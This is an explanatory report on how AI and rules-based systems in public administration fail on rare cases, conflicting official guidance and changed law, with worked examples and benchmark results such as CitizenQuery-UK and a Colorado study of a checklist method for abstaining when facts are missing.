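# How government AI systems fail on rare cases, conflicting guidance and changed law, and how to detect and limit the failures

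## What these systems do and the three conditions that make them fail

Public bodies use software to answer people's questions about tax and benefits, to help officials assess claims and, in some programmes, to decide claims outright. The practice predates the current interest in AI. Australia's Administrative Review Council issued principles for automated decisions in 2004, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for federal agencies, *Automated Decision Making* (2025), is still based on them. It is also widespread. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that United States federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", in an inventory updated in April 2026. These figures cover all federal work, not only benefits.

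These systems handle common questions best. They fail more often when a person's circumstances are unusual, when official sources disagree, or when the law has changed. The harm a failure causes depends on what the system is used for.

### Informing, advising and deciding

An invented benefit illustrates the difference. A winter heating allowance pays 50 a month from November to March to any household with a monthly income below 1,500 and a member aged 70 or over. The claimant must send in an energy bill.

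Some systems only inform the public. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a 71-year-old man that his small private pension disqualifies him from a benefit. He will probably not claim it. Because no official has refused him, he has no decision to appeal, and the agency may never find out about him. A wrong answer can also lead someone to break the law. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how New York City's chatbot for business owners wrongly suggested that employers could take a share of their workers' tips.

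Other systems advise officials by giving a caseworker a summary of the file, a score or a recommended outcome. The caseworker then decides. She is there largely to catch wrong outputs before they do harm. If she misses one, the mistake enters the record under her name and looks like human judgment. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is partly automated when a system gives a summary or a score to the officer who makes the final decision.

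A deciding system starts or stops the payment itself, so its errors take effect at once. The claimant then has to challenge the error, perhaps while going without the money. Australian statutes still typically make a person answerable for the result by treating it as the decision of a nominated office-holder, such as the minister or agency head. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) explains this practice to the officials who instruct the Office's drafters.

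Formal controls can be weakest for systems that only provide information. Canada's directive covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that directs the public to government websites. A public chatbot that tells a pensioner whether she qualifies matches neither example, although she may well treat the reply as a ruling.

### How the systems produce an answer

Systems that do the same job can work very differently, and Rystrøm and colleagues sort them into five classes. A hand-coded system follows rules that people write. A glass-box system derives its rules from past data, but experts can inspect them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. A black-box system also learns from data, but even experts cannot usefully inspect what it has learned. General-purpose systems, such as language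 models, receive broad training, usually from an outside company, before an agency adapts them to its task. Agentic systems are general-purpose systems that take a series of actions towards a goal.

The classes matter to anyone who has to approve a system based on published evidence. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 heavily cited papers on AI in government and found that 50 of them gave too little detail to tell which class of system they had studied. In 41% of the papers, at least one conclusion went beyond what the system studied could support. A finding about "AI in government" may therefore concern a different class of system from the one an agency is about to buy.

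A rules engine is a hand-coded program that applies legal rules. Someone reads the statute and turns each condition into a test. For the heating allowance, the tests would be whether a member of the household is at least 70, income is below 1,500, and a bill is on file. A claimant or clerk enters the facts in fixed fields, and the program runs the tests and pays 50 if all of them pass. The same facts always give the same result, and a programmer can trace which test produced it.

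A traceable result can still be wrong. The program can use only the facts it has fields for, and it applies a badly written rule exactly as coded. Legal scholars cited by Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the failures of benefit platforms in Florida, Texas and California mostly to incorrectly coded rules and software that distorts policy. Even a rule that is easy to read can produce wrong results. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a test that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave. A large system can also hold thousands of intersecting rules, more than any one person can keep in mind.

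A language model has no such list of tests. It breaks the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into numbers that represent some of its meaning and position. Layers of calculation turn those numbers into a prediction of which token is likely to come next. The model adds a token and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The UK government's guidance page *AI Insights: Generative AI* (2025) describes the result as the most likely output for a given input, with no guarantee that it is correct. For a common question, the most likely text is often correct. For a question with few parallels in the training text, the model can produce an equally fluent answer that fits the usual case but not the one in question.

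A model's training material also stops at some date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around this by fetching relevant documents for the model to answer from. Developers cut the agency's documents into short passages and convert each into numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, ranks them and gives the model the best ones along with the question. The team that built *GOV.UK Chat*, the British government's chatbot, preferred RAG to further training of a model because GOV.UK's pages change so often.

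RAG moves part of the problem into the search. The search ranks pages by closeness of meaning, not by legal authority or date, so a superseded page can rank as high as its replacement unless the developers prevent it. The UK government warns in the companion page, *AI Insights: RAG Systems* (2025), that the model may still invent details to make a coherent reply if the search returns incomplete or contradictory passages.

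Many people would not call a rules engine AI. Recital 12 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to exclude systems based on rules that only humans have defined, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). But the boundary is unclear. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give no exhaustive list of the systems that count as AI, and the legal blog Data Protection Report argued in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) that the draft guidelines had magnified contradictions in the recital. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* avoids this question by covering any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers, including rules-based systems.

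The Canadian approach is more useful for studying failure. Unusual facts and amended statutes cause errors in rules engines as readily as in chatbots, and investigators have documented the failures of rule-based programs far better. Many systems also combine the two, for instance when a chatbot passes a calculation to a rules engine, and a claimant who receives the wrong amount is affected the same way whichever part made the error.

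### The three conditions

A rare case is a combination of facts that applies to few people and that the system's designers or testers may never have seen. For example, a 74-year-old widow lives on a canal boat and heats it with bottled gas. She meets the age and income conditions for the heating allowance, but she has no energy account and so no energy bill. Each of these facts is ordinary, but nobody planned for the combination. Models that learn from past cases have a related weakness. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a simple learned model can often reach acceptable accuracy most easily by fitting the majority and neglecting complex edge cases.

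Guidance conflicts when two official sources give different answers to the same question. For example, a national agency's page might give 31 January as the deadline for claiming an allowance, while a city council's page gives 31 March. A person who reads both pages can see that the dates differ. A chatbot that retrieves only one page will state its date with no sign of doubt, and may give the other date if the question is worded differently.

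A change in the law can lead to two opposite errors. Suppose parliament lowers the income limit from 1,500 to 1,300 for payments from 1 January, and a man with an income of 1,400 asks in February what he is due. He should receive the allowance for December and nothing for February. A system that applies the old limit to February is using stale law, a rule that no longer governs the events it is applied to. A system that applies the new limit to December shows newer-law bias, because it judges past events by the current rule. The correct answer depends on the as-of date, the date whose law governs the question, and a person asking for help may not think to mention it.

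The three conditions can also occur together. Along with the new income limit, parliament lets people who live on boats claim with fuel receipts instead of an energy bill. This exception applies to a few hundred households. The national agency updates its page, but the council does not. When the widow asks in January whether she can claim, her case is rare, the official pages disagree and the law is a few weeks old. A rules engine without the new exception rejects her form because it has no energy bill. A language model that relies on its training alone has no information about the exception. A RAG system may retrieve the council's page, the national page, or both. If it retrieves both, it has to produce one answer from two pages that contradict each other.

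Fixing one of these conditions leaves the others in place. Loading the new statute into the system deals with the change in the law, but the council's page still lists a bill as a requirement. Testers who compare the two pages on popular questions will miss the conflict, because questions about boats are rare.

### Why the errors weigh more in government

Someone who claims the heating allowance cannot get it elsewhere, whereas a shopper who gets poor answers from one company's chatbot can go to another company. The people who depend on such payments often have little to fall back on. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation of cancelled income support, reports that recipients of Australia's main unemployment payment live below the poverty line and warns that losing it can be catastrophic.

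A public body must also decide every case lawfully, so a good average score is not enough. If a system applies a statute correctly to 99 claimants and wrongly to the hundredth, the hundredth still has an unlawful decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies that automated systems must meet the same standards of legality, fairness, rationality and transparency as other administrative action. Fairness includes treating like cases alike. Language models raise a difficulty here that rules engines do not, because two people with identical facts may get different answers if they word their questions differently.

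An official who misreads a rule gets her own caseload wrong, but a fault in shared software affects everyone whose facts match it for as long as it goes unnoticed. This doesn't justify leaving everything to officials, who also make mistakes, and less uniform ones. The Ombudsman credits well-designed automation with more consistent decisions, and once someone understands a uniform error, the agency can usually search its records for the other people it affected.

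### Detecting, bounding and containing a failure

Detecting a failure means finding out that the system's output is wrong, through tests before launch or through monitoring and complaints afterwards. Bounding a failure means limiting in advance what the system may answer or do, to restrict how far an error can reach. One long-standing bound comes from the Administrative Review Council, which took the view that systems that make decisions are generally suitable only where the law leaves no discretion. Containing a failure means that, once somebody has noticed it, the agency stops the harm from spreading, finds the people affected and corrects their cases.

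All three went wrong in the case that the Ombudsman investigated. Australian job seekers must complete tasks such as attending appointments to receive income support. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of people who persistently failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. An amendment then gave officials discretion, so somebody had to consider the person's circumstances first. *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* (iTnews) reports that nobody coded this new step into the software and that officials did not carry it out themselves. The system cancelled the payments of 964 people. *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* (Michael West Media, 2025) dates the cancellations to between April 2022 and July 2024.

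Quality checks at the two agencies responsible missed the error. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the employment department had draft advice in March 2024 that it risked acting contrary to law, but did not pause the cancellations until July. Another 45 people then lost their payments through automatic cancellations under a related provision, which the department did not stop until September. In the Ombudsman's view, the department appeared to have passed the risk of waiting on to the job seekers.

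## Finding the rare cases before launch

The simplest test before launch is to collect questions, have the system answer them and count the right answers. The resulting percentage mostly reflects how well the system answers common questions.

### What an average score hides

Suppose 95% of the questions that reach a benefits chatbot are common, and the chatbot answers 92% of them correctly. The other 5% are about rare cases, and it answers half of those correctly. Its overall score is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 50%, or 89.9%, and the rare cases account for about a quarter of all the wrong answers. An official who sees only "90% accurate" has no reason to suspect that people with rare cases get a wrong answer half the time.

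A team trying to raise overall accuracy has little reason to work on rare cases. Fixing all of them would add 2.5 percentage points, while raising accuracy on common questions from 92% to 95% would add almost 2.9.

Scoring the rare cases separately would solve this problem only if the test included some, and a random sample often doesn't. If a situation comes up once in 1,000 questions, the chance that a random test of 1,000 questions misses it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The team would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of including the situation even once, and might still have only one answer to judge. Members of the public are likely to raise the situation sooner, because they ask so many questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that two pilots of the British government's chatbot drew 26,000 questions.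 At that volume, a one-in-1,000 situation would come up about 26 times.

Even a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails at a true rate p, the chance that it answers n independent questions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three. For 1,000 questions the limit is 0.3%, which still allows 78 wrong answers in 26,000. For 30 questions on rare cases it is 10%.

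The rule of three can also give an upper limit on the success rate of a system that fails every trial. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) took seven eligibility questions that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong and asked each one ten more times. All 70 answers were wrong. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the model's success rate at 4.3%, close to the exact figure of 4.19%. When the researchers repeated the full set of 68 questions a month later, the model, still under the same name, got only one wrong, down from seven. The limit therefore applied only to the model as it stood on the day of the test.

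Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict behaviours that may be too rare to appear in a test sample, such as helping someone make dangerous chemicals. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then use the way the highest probabilities rise with more queries to forecast behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many. The method may not carry over to benefit errors, and a forecast would not show an agency which households are at risk.

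### CitizenQuery-UK

CitizenQuery-UK is a public test of how well language models answer questions about British government services. To build it, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, copied the text of 2,781 gov.uk pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and answers from each page. The model also invented a person to ask each question, with an age, income, education and region. To make the questions sound natural, they drew on how people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. After cleaning, they had 22,066 question-answer pairs in 16 subject areas.

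Eleven models then took the test. Seven of them answered 7,355 questions each, and four ChatGPT models answered 500. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into single claims and checked each claim against the facts in the reference answer. The score combines two quantities:

- Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims in the answer.
- Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, with a maximum of 1.

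The score, called F1@K, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the reference contains ten facts and nine of an answer's twelve claims are supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and the score is 0.82.

These are the results when the models saw no sample answers first, a set-up known as zero-shot:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer | Average extra claims |
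|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.183 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.217 | 0.16% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.233 | 0.71% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.245 | 0.00% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.226 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.329 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.810 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.20% | 14.0 |
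| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 0.22% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.787 | 0.938 | 0.319 | 0.60% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.320 | 0.40% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 0.269 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

Every model's median is higher than its mean, so a minority of very poor answers pulls each average down. ChatGPT o3 has the highest median, but six other models have an equal or higher mean. As a rough illustration, if five in six answers scored 0.97 and the sixth scored zero, the mean would be 0.81 and the spread slightly wider than o3's. Someone who tried o3 on a handful of questions would probably be impressed.

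The models almost never declined to answer. Their refusal rates ranged from 0% to 1.37%, and only Kimi K2's was clearly above the error rate of the tool that detected refusals. The Open Data Institute, the British research body that led the project, said that "no advice is better than bad advice" for questions of this kind.

Open Data Institute researchers also published some of the wrong answers. GPT-OSS 20B wrote that a carer qualifies for Guardian's Allowance only as the guardian of a child who has died, when the payment is for people who bring up a child whose parents have died. Qwen3 32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available in Scotland. The second mistake is typical of a rare-case failure, since the answer would be right for most of the UK but is wrong for Scotland.

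The paper's results do not separate common questions from uncommon ones, so they cannot confirm that the poor answers are the rare cases. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* did report that quality varied "particularly for specialised or less-common queries". The test gives obscure topics more weight than ordinary traffic would, because the researchers aimed for nine pairs from every page, however few people read it. But they also told the question writer to ask about "definite information only", which steers it away from questions whose answer depends on one more fact about the person, and rare cases tend to be of that kind.

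A language model wrote the reference answers. Three people checked the same 100 pairs twice, and the team then adjusted its instructions. Even if all 100 had been correct, up to 3% of the references, or about 660, could still be wrong by the rule of three. In one published example, an employer who is implausibly under 18 needs money from the tax authority to refund an employee. According to the reference answer, payment usually takes three weeks "but it can take up to 10 days" if the employer gives bank details. The intended meaning is presumably that bank details make payment faster.

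The four ChatGPT results are also less precise than the others. Each mean comes from 500 questions with a spread of about 0.33, so its margin of error is roughly ±0.03, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the four.

### What a high score can conceal

The last column of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the scores. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the highest mean score, 0.873, yet its answers make on average almost 17 more claims than the reference has facts. If a reference had ten facts, an answer made 26 claims, and each fact supported one claim, precision would be 10/26 and the score could not exceed 0.56. For the score to reach 0.87, the judge would have to accept about 20 of the 26 claims as supported by those ten facts.

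Some of this may be legitimate, since one fact can support several narrower claims. Llama 3.1 8B may also have been too generous as a judge. It was also one of the models being tested, and Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers. They report that it agreed closely with human markers on a sample of 100 outputs, which makes gross leniency less likely but doesn't explain the arithmetic. Doubts about using language models as judges extend beyond this project. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested the method on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal.

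A more serious problem for rare cases is that recall counts supported claims regardless of which facts they cover. In the example of the widow on the canal boat, the reference answer on the heating allowance might contain ten facts, including that boat-dwellers may send fuel receipts. A chatbot could make ten accurate claims about age, income, payment months and how to apply, never mention fuel receipts, and score a perfect 1. If it made 20 supported claims and added the false claim that people without an energy bill cannot apply, it would still score 0.98, but the widow would miss out on the allowance if she believed it.

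Making the models more concise did not reliably help. When the researchers showed each model three sample answers, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored worse. Across all eleven models, mean scores fell for six and rose for five. An earlier version of the project, *OpenGovCorpus* by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, had reported strong gains from sample answers, using 7,500 pairs and a different scoring method. An agency that changes its instructions to a model should therefore measure the effect on its own questions.

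The scores also go out of date. The reference answers stay fixed while gov.uk changes, so a model that gives the current rule may lose marks. Majithia and colleagues therefore plan regular updates. They also tested models answering from memory, whereas a government chatbot normally uses retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval could remove many of the errors in the test and introduce others, such as an answer drawn from the wrong page. A high CitizenQuery score is a reason to consider a model, but it doesn't measure how well the agency's complete system works.

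### Writing test questions from the law

Rare cases may not turn up in a sample, so someone has to write them. The best place to begin is the law. A tester reads the statute, the regulations and the official guidance and lists every condition, exception, amount, age and date on its own line. Each line needs at least one question about a person who meets the condition and one about a person who doesn't. This list covers more than a test modelled on a website. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) used 292 questions, written to match the amount of material the site held on each theme. That is a sensible way to check breadth, but a one-line exception has very little chance of appearing in such a test.

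Amounts and dates each need several test questions because mistakes are common around them. Under the original rule, the heating allowance goes to households with an income "below 1,500". A system that treats this as "1,500 or below" gives the right answer for every income except exactly 1,500, so the tester asks about 1,499, 1,500 and 1,501. For the age condition, the tester asks about a woman of 69, a woman of 70, and a woman who turns 70 halfway through January. The rule as stated leaves unclear whether the last woman is entitled for January. It is better for the agency's lawyers to discover this while writing tests than for a chatbot to make up an answer.

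Real programmes can have two thresholds close together. In SNAP, the American food-aid programme, people are exempt from the general work requirements at 60, but a separate time limit for adults without dependants now applies through age 64. Ponak says in *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* that existing tests do not cover this distinction. A tester would ask about people aged 59, 60, 64 and 65, and especially about someone aged 62, who is exempt from the general work requirements but subject to the time limit.

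A language model can draft such questions. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) includes a prompt for generating multiple-choice questions about European Union law. Each scenario must sit exactly on a boundary, the wrong options must be mistakes a lawyer could plausibly make, and the model must not invent provisions.

### Combining circumstances

The widow's case is rare because of her combination of circumstances, so testing one condition at a time would not find it. As facts are added, there are soon too many combinations to test them all. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 different households, and a real benefit depends on far more than ten.

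Software testers reduce the number by covering every pair of facts instead. Here are four households that do this for three facts:

| Household | Lives on a boat | Has a lodger | Turned 70 this winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | no | yes | yes |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairings. Four tests replace eight, and the reduction grows rapidly with the number of facts. Six well-chosen households cover every pair among ten yes-or-no facts. Testers call such a list a covering array. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the same method can cover every combination of three or more facts, but this takes more tests. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that researchers have recently begun to use the method on language models.

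Covering every pair of facts can miss faults that need three or more. None of the four households combines living on a boat, having a lodger and turning 70 this winter, so a fault that needs all three would go unnoticed. The tester should add by hand any larger combination that the law singles out or that caseworkers have seen.

The number of facts may also matter less than how the exceptions fit together. Simpson and colleagues built 56 questions on one requirement for British citizenship by combining three yes-or-no facts with seven ages. Every model they tried on this set answered all 56 correctly. The models had more trouble with exceptions to exceptions. For example, a claimant for the heating allowance might need an energy bill unless she lives on a boat, but still need one if the boat has a mains connection. On 68 questions about an invented law with such chains, Claude Opus 4.6 made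 seven mistakes in March 2026, each time refusing someone who qualified. GPT-5.4 made none. These results need independent confirmation because the researchers' company has developed a rules engine that competes with language models on this task.

To reduce the wrong refusals, they rewrote the prompt to make the model consider each exemption separately. Wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but the model approved 20 people who did not qualify, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. This would have looked like an improvement on a test set made up only of people who qualify under an exception. Every such question therefore needs a nearly identical one with the opposite answer, such as a second widow whose boat has a mains connection.

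### Generating cases automatically

Most of the 2026 work on generating unusual test cases comes from outside public services. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates them for customer-service agents. The program extracts the rules from a company's policy document, keeps the five most important and forms every combination of them, 32 at most. A language model removes combinations whose conditions cannot occur together. The program then looks for database records that fit each remaining combination, writes the customer's request and the expected response, and checks both against the records. For example, if a request should fail because a ticket is non-refundable, the database must list that ticket as non-refundable.

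A benefits agency could use the procedure, but it would have to drop the limit of five rules, since an exception for a few hundred boat-dwellers would be unlikely to be included. Abichandani and colleagues also warn that their checks do not guarantee that the program interprets each rule correctly. They tested the method on airline, retail and device-management tasks, and measured whether the generated cases improved the agents. They did not count how many unknown faults the cases exposed, which an agency would want to know before launch.

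Two projects closer to government address unreliable reference answers by using code to compute the answers. *TaxBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that prepare tax returns, was still under development in July at DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. An accountant designed ten American tax cases, and a language model varied the taxpayers' facts to bring more rules into play, producing 55 scenarios. Coded rules compute the correct return for each scenario, and an accountant checked every rule against its legal source. *DeonticBench* (2026) likewise supplies reference programs with its 6,232 tasks on American tax, immigration and housing law and on airline baggage rules. Leading models remained weak on its difficult subsets, and letting them reason for longer did not consistently help. Errors in the coded rules can make the expected answers wrong, but an expert can check a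 rule once and rely on it in every scenario that uses it.

### What the law does not show

The original heating allowance requires an energy bill and doesn't mention boats. A tester who worked only from the statute might never think of someone who lives on a boat and has no energy account, but the caseworker who dealt with her last winter would immediately.

Past complaints and appeals record some of these rare cases. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends adding similar cases to the test set whenever a live system fails, and recording where each case came from. An agency can collect such cases before launch, because it already has files from the years when people claimed by telephone or on paper. A tester can start with the appeals the agency lost, remove anything that identifies the claimant, restate the facts as the person might have put them to a chatbot, and take the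 correct answer from the appeal decision. These files leave out everyone who gave up without complaining, but caseworkers and advice charities may know some of them.

Spreading the questions across the stages of a claim also helps. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* sorts SNAP questions by stage, from the first enquiry through application, denial and renewal to the recovery of overpayments. Results varied considerably between stages, and Vals AI did not consider them good enough at any stage. The company has since marked this version of the benchmark as archived.

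Experts who write such questions soon find weaknesses. Ponak's pilot had only 30 questions, with expert-validated answers, and tested small, older models. The models generally did well enough on income limits and simple households. They did poorly on recent changes, state variations, and what Ponak calls layered edge cases, such as families whose members have different immigration statuses. One small model averaged about 40% without access to the policy documents.

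The share of rare cases depends on who will use the system. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots for caseworkers at non-profit organisations and saw a possible benefit for clients "whose situations may be less common". Experienced caseworkers presumably look up what they don't already know, so more of their questions may be about rare cases. If rare cases made up 30% of their questions instead of 5%, the same chatbot that scored 90% at the start of this section would score 79%.

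An agency needs a random set of questions to estimate how often the public will get a wrong answer, and a written set of difficult questions to find errors. Each set needs its own score, because questions chosen for their difficulty cannot show how common errors are, even with the rule of three, which assumes a random sample. The written set also needs a rule about severity, because an average can hide one answer that costs someone her income. The University of Notre Dame's *Test launch and maintain*, a guide for staff who build chatbots, advises them to set the pass mark before testing and to let a single harmful answer block the launch, whatever the overall numbers.

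## Making a system hold back when facts are missing

A tester can write a question that includes every fact the answer depends on, but claimants often leave some out because they don't know which facts matter. The widow on the canal boat might tell a chatbot only that she is 74, lives alone on 1,100 a month and wants help with heating. The original rule also requires an energy bill. If the chatbot tells her she qualifies, it is treating her like the usual claimant, who has a bill. It should instead ask how she pays for her heating.

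A system abstains when it declines to answer or decide because it lacks facts or grounds. A chatbot can abstain by asking the person for the missing fact. A system that pays claims has to hold the claim until somebody supplies the fact, so the claimant waits longer.

American law recognises both risks in unemployment insurance. The federal standard for deciding claims, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 617* (2010), requires a state agency to obtain enough facts before it decides, and the agency may not pass that responsibility to the claimant or the employer. But the investigation should not be so exhaustive that it unduly delays payment. A standard with the same title now appears in *Appendix B to Part 618* (2020).

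### The Colorado study

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of abstention in benefit decisions, carried out by Stanford University and the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment. The researchers used the department's internal guide for adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims. The guide lists the facts an adjudicator must establish on each issue and explains when to ask for more information.

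The researchers wrote 250 questions on issues including quitting, dismissal for misconduct and doubts about availability for work. Of these, 111 contained every fact needed for an answer. The researchers withheld between one and four decisive facts from the other 139 (56%), so the correct answer to those was "inconclusive". One case concerned a worker dismissed over a non-prescribed controlled substance at work, where the law sets five requirements. Standard models decided the case correctly when the description covered all five, but they still gave a decision when it covered only four.

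The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. All four received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance through retrieval-augmented generation. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the researchers' own method, SPEC, in the last row.

| System | All cases | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
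|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 48% | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 54% | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 44% | 90% | 8% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The four systems averaged about 15% on the incomplete cases. A program that replied "inconclusive" to every question would have scored 56% overall, more than any of them.

The systems did worst when only one fact was missing, because such a case looks almost complete. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each got 7% of those cases right. GPT 5.2 got 70% right when four facts were missing, but most of the four systems' scores on incomplete cases were below 35%. SPEC scored between 83% and 100%, depending on how many facts were missing.

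Sonnet 4.5's errors were also mostly wrongful denials. It declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none contained a disqualifying fact. In a real claim, each of these denials could leave an unemployed person without income. A wrongful approval does harm later, when the agency asks for the money back.

Retrieval did not prevent any of this, because it supplies the rule but not the claimant's missing facts. The instructions may also have made matters worse, because they asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and did not mention that a system could decline to give one. The 15% therefore describes systems that nobody had told to hold back, and a busy official might well use them the same way.

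### The checklist method

SPEC stands for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It requires the system to look for missing facts before it may decide. Afane and colleagues define the missing part with a formula. Let q be the description of the claimant's situation, F the facts stated in it, and R the requirements in the legal materials. The information gap is

G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by facts F in q}

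G is the list of requirements that the stated facts do not support. If G is empty, the system decides. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and names what is missing.

One of the researchers' examples is a worker whose employer permanently cut his pay from $35 to $25 an hour, citing its budget. He quit within a week. The usual rate for the job in that area is $32 to $38. SPEC would handle his claim in five steps:

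1. The system retrieves every relevant passage from the guide, keeping the exact wording and leaving multi-part rules whole. It draws no conclusions yet.
2. A first agent, which is a language model with its own instructions, turns the passages into a checklist. The pay cut must have been unreasonable, and the worker must have objected and not accepted the new terms. The guide also tells adjudicators to consider whether the employer cut one person's pay or everyone's.
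3. A second agent compares each item with the facts. It marks the item as satisfied and quotes the supporting words, or marks it as unaddressed. An unaddressed item is a critical gap if a statute or case law requires it, or if it could change the outcome.
4. A third agent reviews the work of the other two and can overrule it. Here it would have to judge whether quitting within a week is enough to show that the worker objected.
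5. The system decides if no critical gap remains. In this case it would probably ask whether the employer had cut other workers' pay, because the description doesn't mention them.

Another language model reads each question at the start and writes instructions for the agents to suit it.

The agents follow fixed rules about evidence. They accept a stated fact unless another stated fact contradicts it, and they may not treat silence as proof that something did or did not happen. A disagreement between the claimant and employer on a decisive point counts as a gap in the facts. To judge how serious someone's misconduct was, the agents need facts about its frequency, extent and intent. Similarly, under the federal standard, the statement that an employer discharged a worker "for misconduct" is a conclusion, while the fact that the worker destroyed a machine is evidence an agency can use.

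Taken literally, the formula treats a failed requirement as missing information. For example, a household with an income of 2,000 fails the income test for the heating allowance and should be refused, but the formula would ask for more information. SPEC evidently avoids this in practice, since it got 90% of the ineligible cases right, probably because its agents also check whether a missing fact could change the outcome. Anyone copying the formula would be safer labelling each requirement as met, failed or unknown. If a claimant must meet every condition, the system can then refuse the claim after one failure without asking about the rest.

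A rules engine can partly do this with a compulsory field, which stops the claim until somebody fills it in. The legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s worked similarly, but specialists had to code the law provision by provision. SPEC leaves that work to a language model, which can miss a requirement or misread a fact.

### How much each part contributes

To see which parts of SPEC mattered, Afane and colleagues removed or merged them one at a time:

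| Version | All cases | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Fixed instructions for every question | 84% | 86% | 83% |
| One agent does all three jobs | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| No separate agent to extract requirements | 78% | 85% | 73% |
| No separate reviewer | 77% | 85% | 70% |

They conclude that the reviewer contributes most, but the numbers support this only weakly. With 139 incomplete cases, a score near 73% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the three lowest versions are too close to rank. The drop of 14 to 19 points from the full system is more convincing.

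An agency on a small budget could get much of SPEC's benefit from a single agent with a checklist, at a lower computing cost. Sonnet 4.5, the model used in the main version of SPEC, scored 42% overall with plain instructions and 64% with strict instructions to hold back when facts were missing. The one-agent version of the checklist scored 78%, and the full version scored 89%.

SPEC's results still depend on the underlying model. With Gemini 3, it decided more readily and overlooked more missing facts, while with GPT 5.2 it held back more, including on cases where nothing was missing. An agency that changes the model needs to run the test again.

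Even at 89%, SPEC decided about 15 of the 139 incomplete cases too early. Long checklists make such errors more likely. If a claim depends on ten requirements and the system judges each correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it judges all ten correctly only 82% of the time. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of six language models on insurance claims, found that high accuracy on single judgments did not ensure a correct decision on the whole claim.

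The study has other limits. The researchers created its incomplete cases by completely removing facts from complete ones. In a real file, a fact may be present but ambiguous, or the parties may dispute whether it matters. All the questions concern Colorado's unemployment law, the same team wrote the questions and SPEC, and no adjudicator used the system on live claims. The questions are public but the guide is not, which makes the work harder for outsiders to repeat. The next test should use actual adjudication records.

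### The cost of holding back too often

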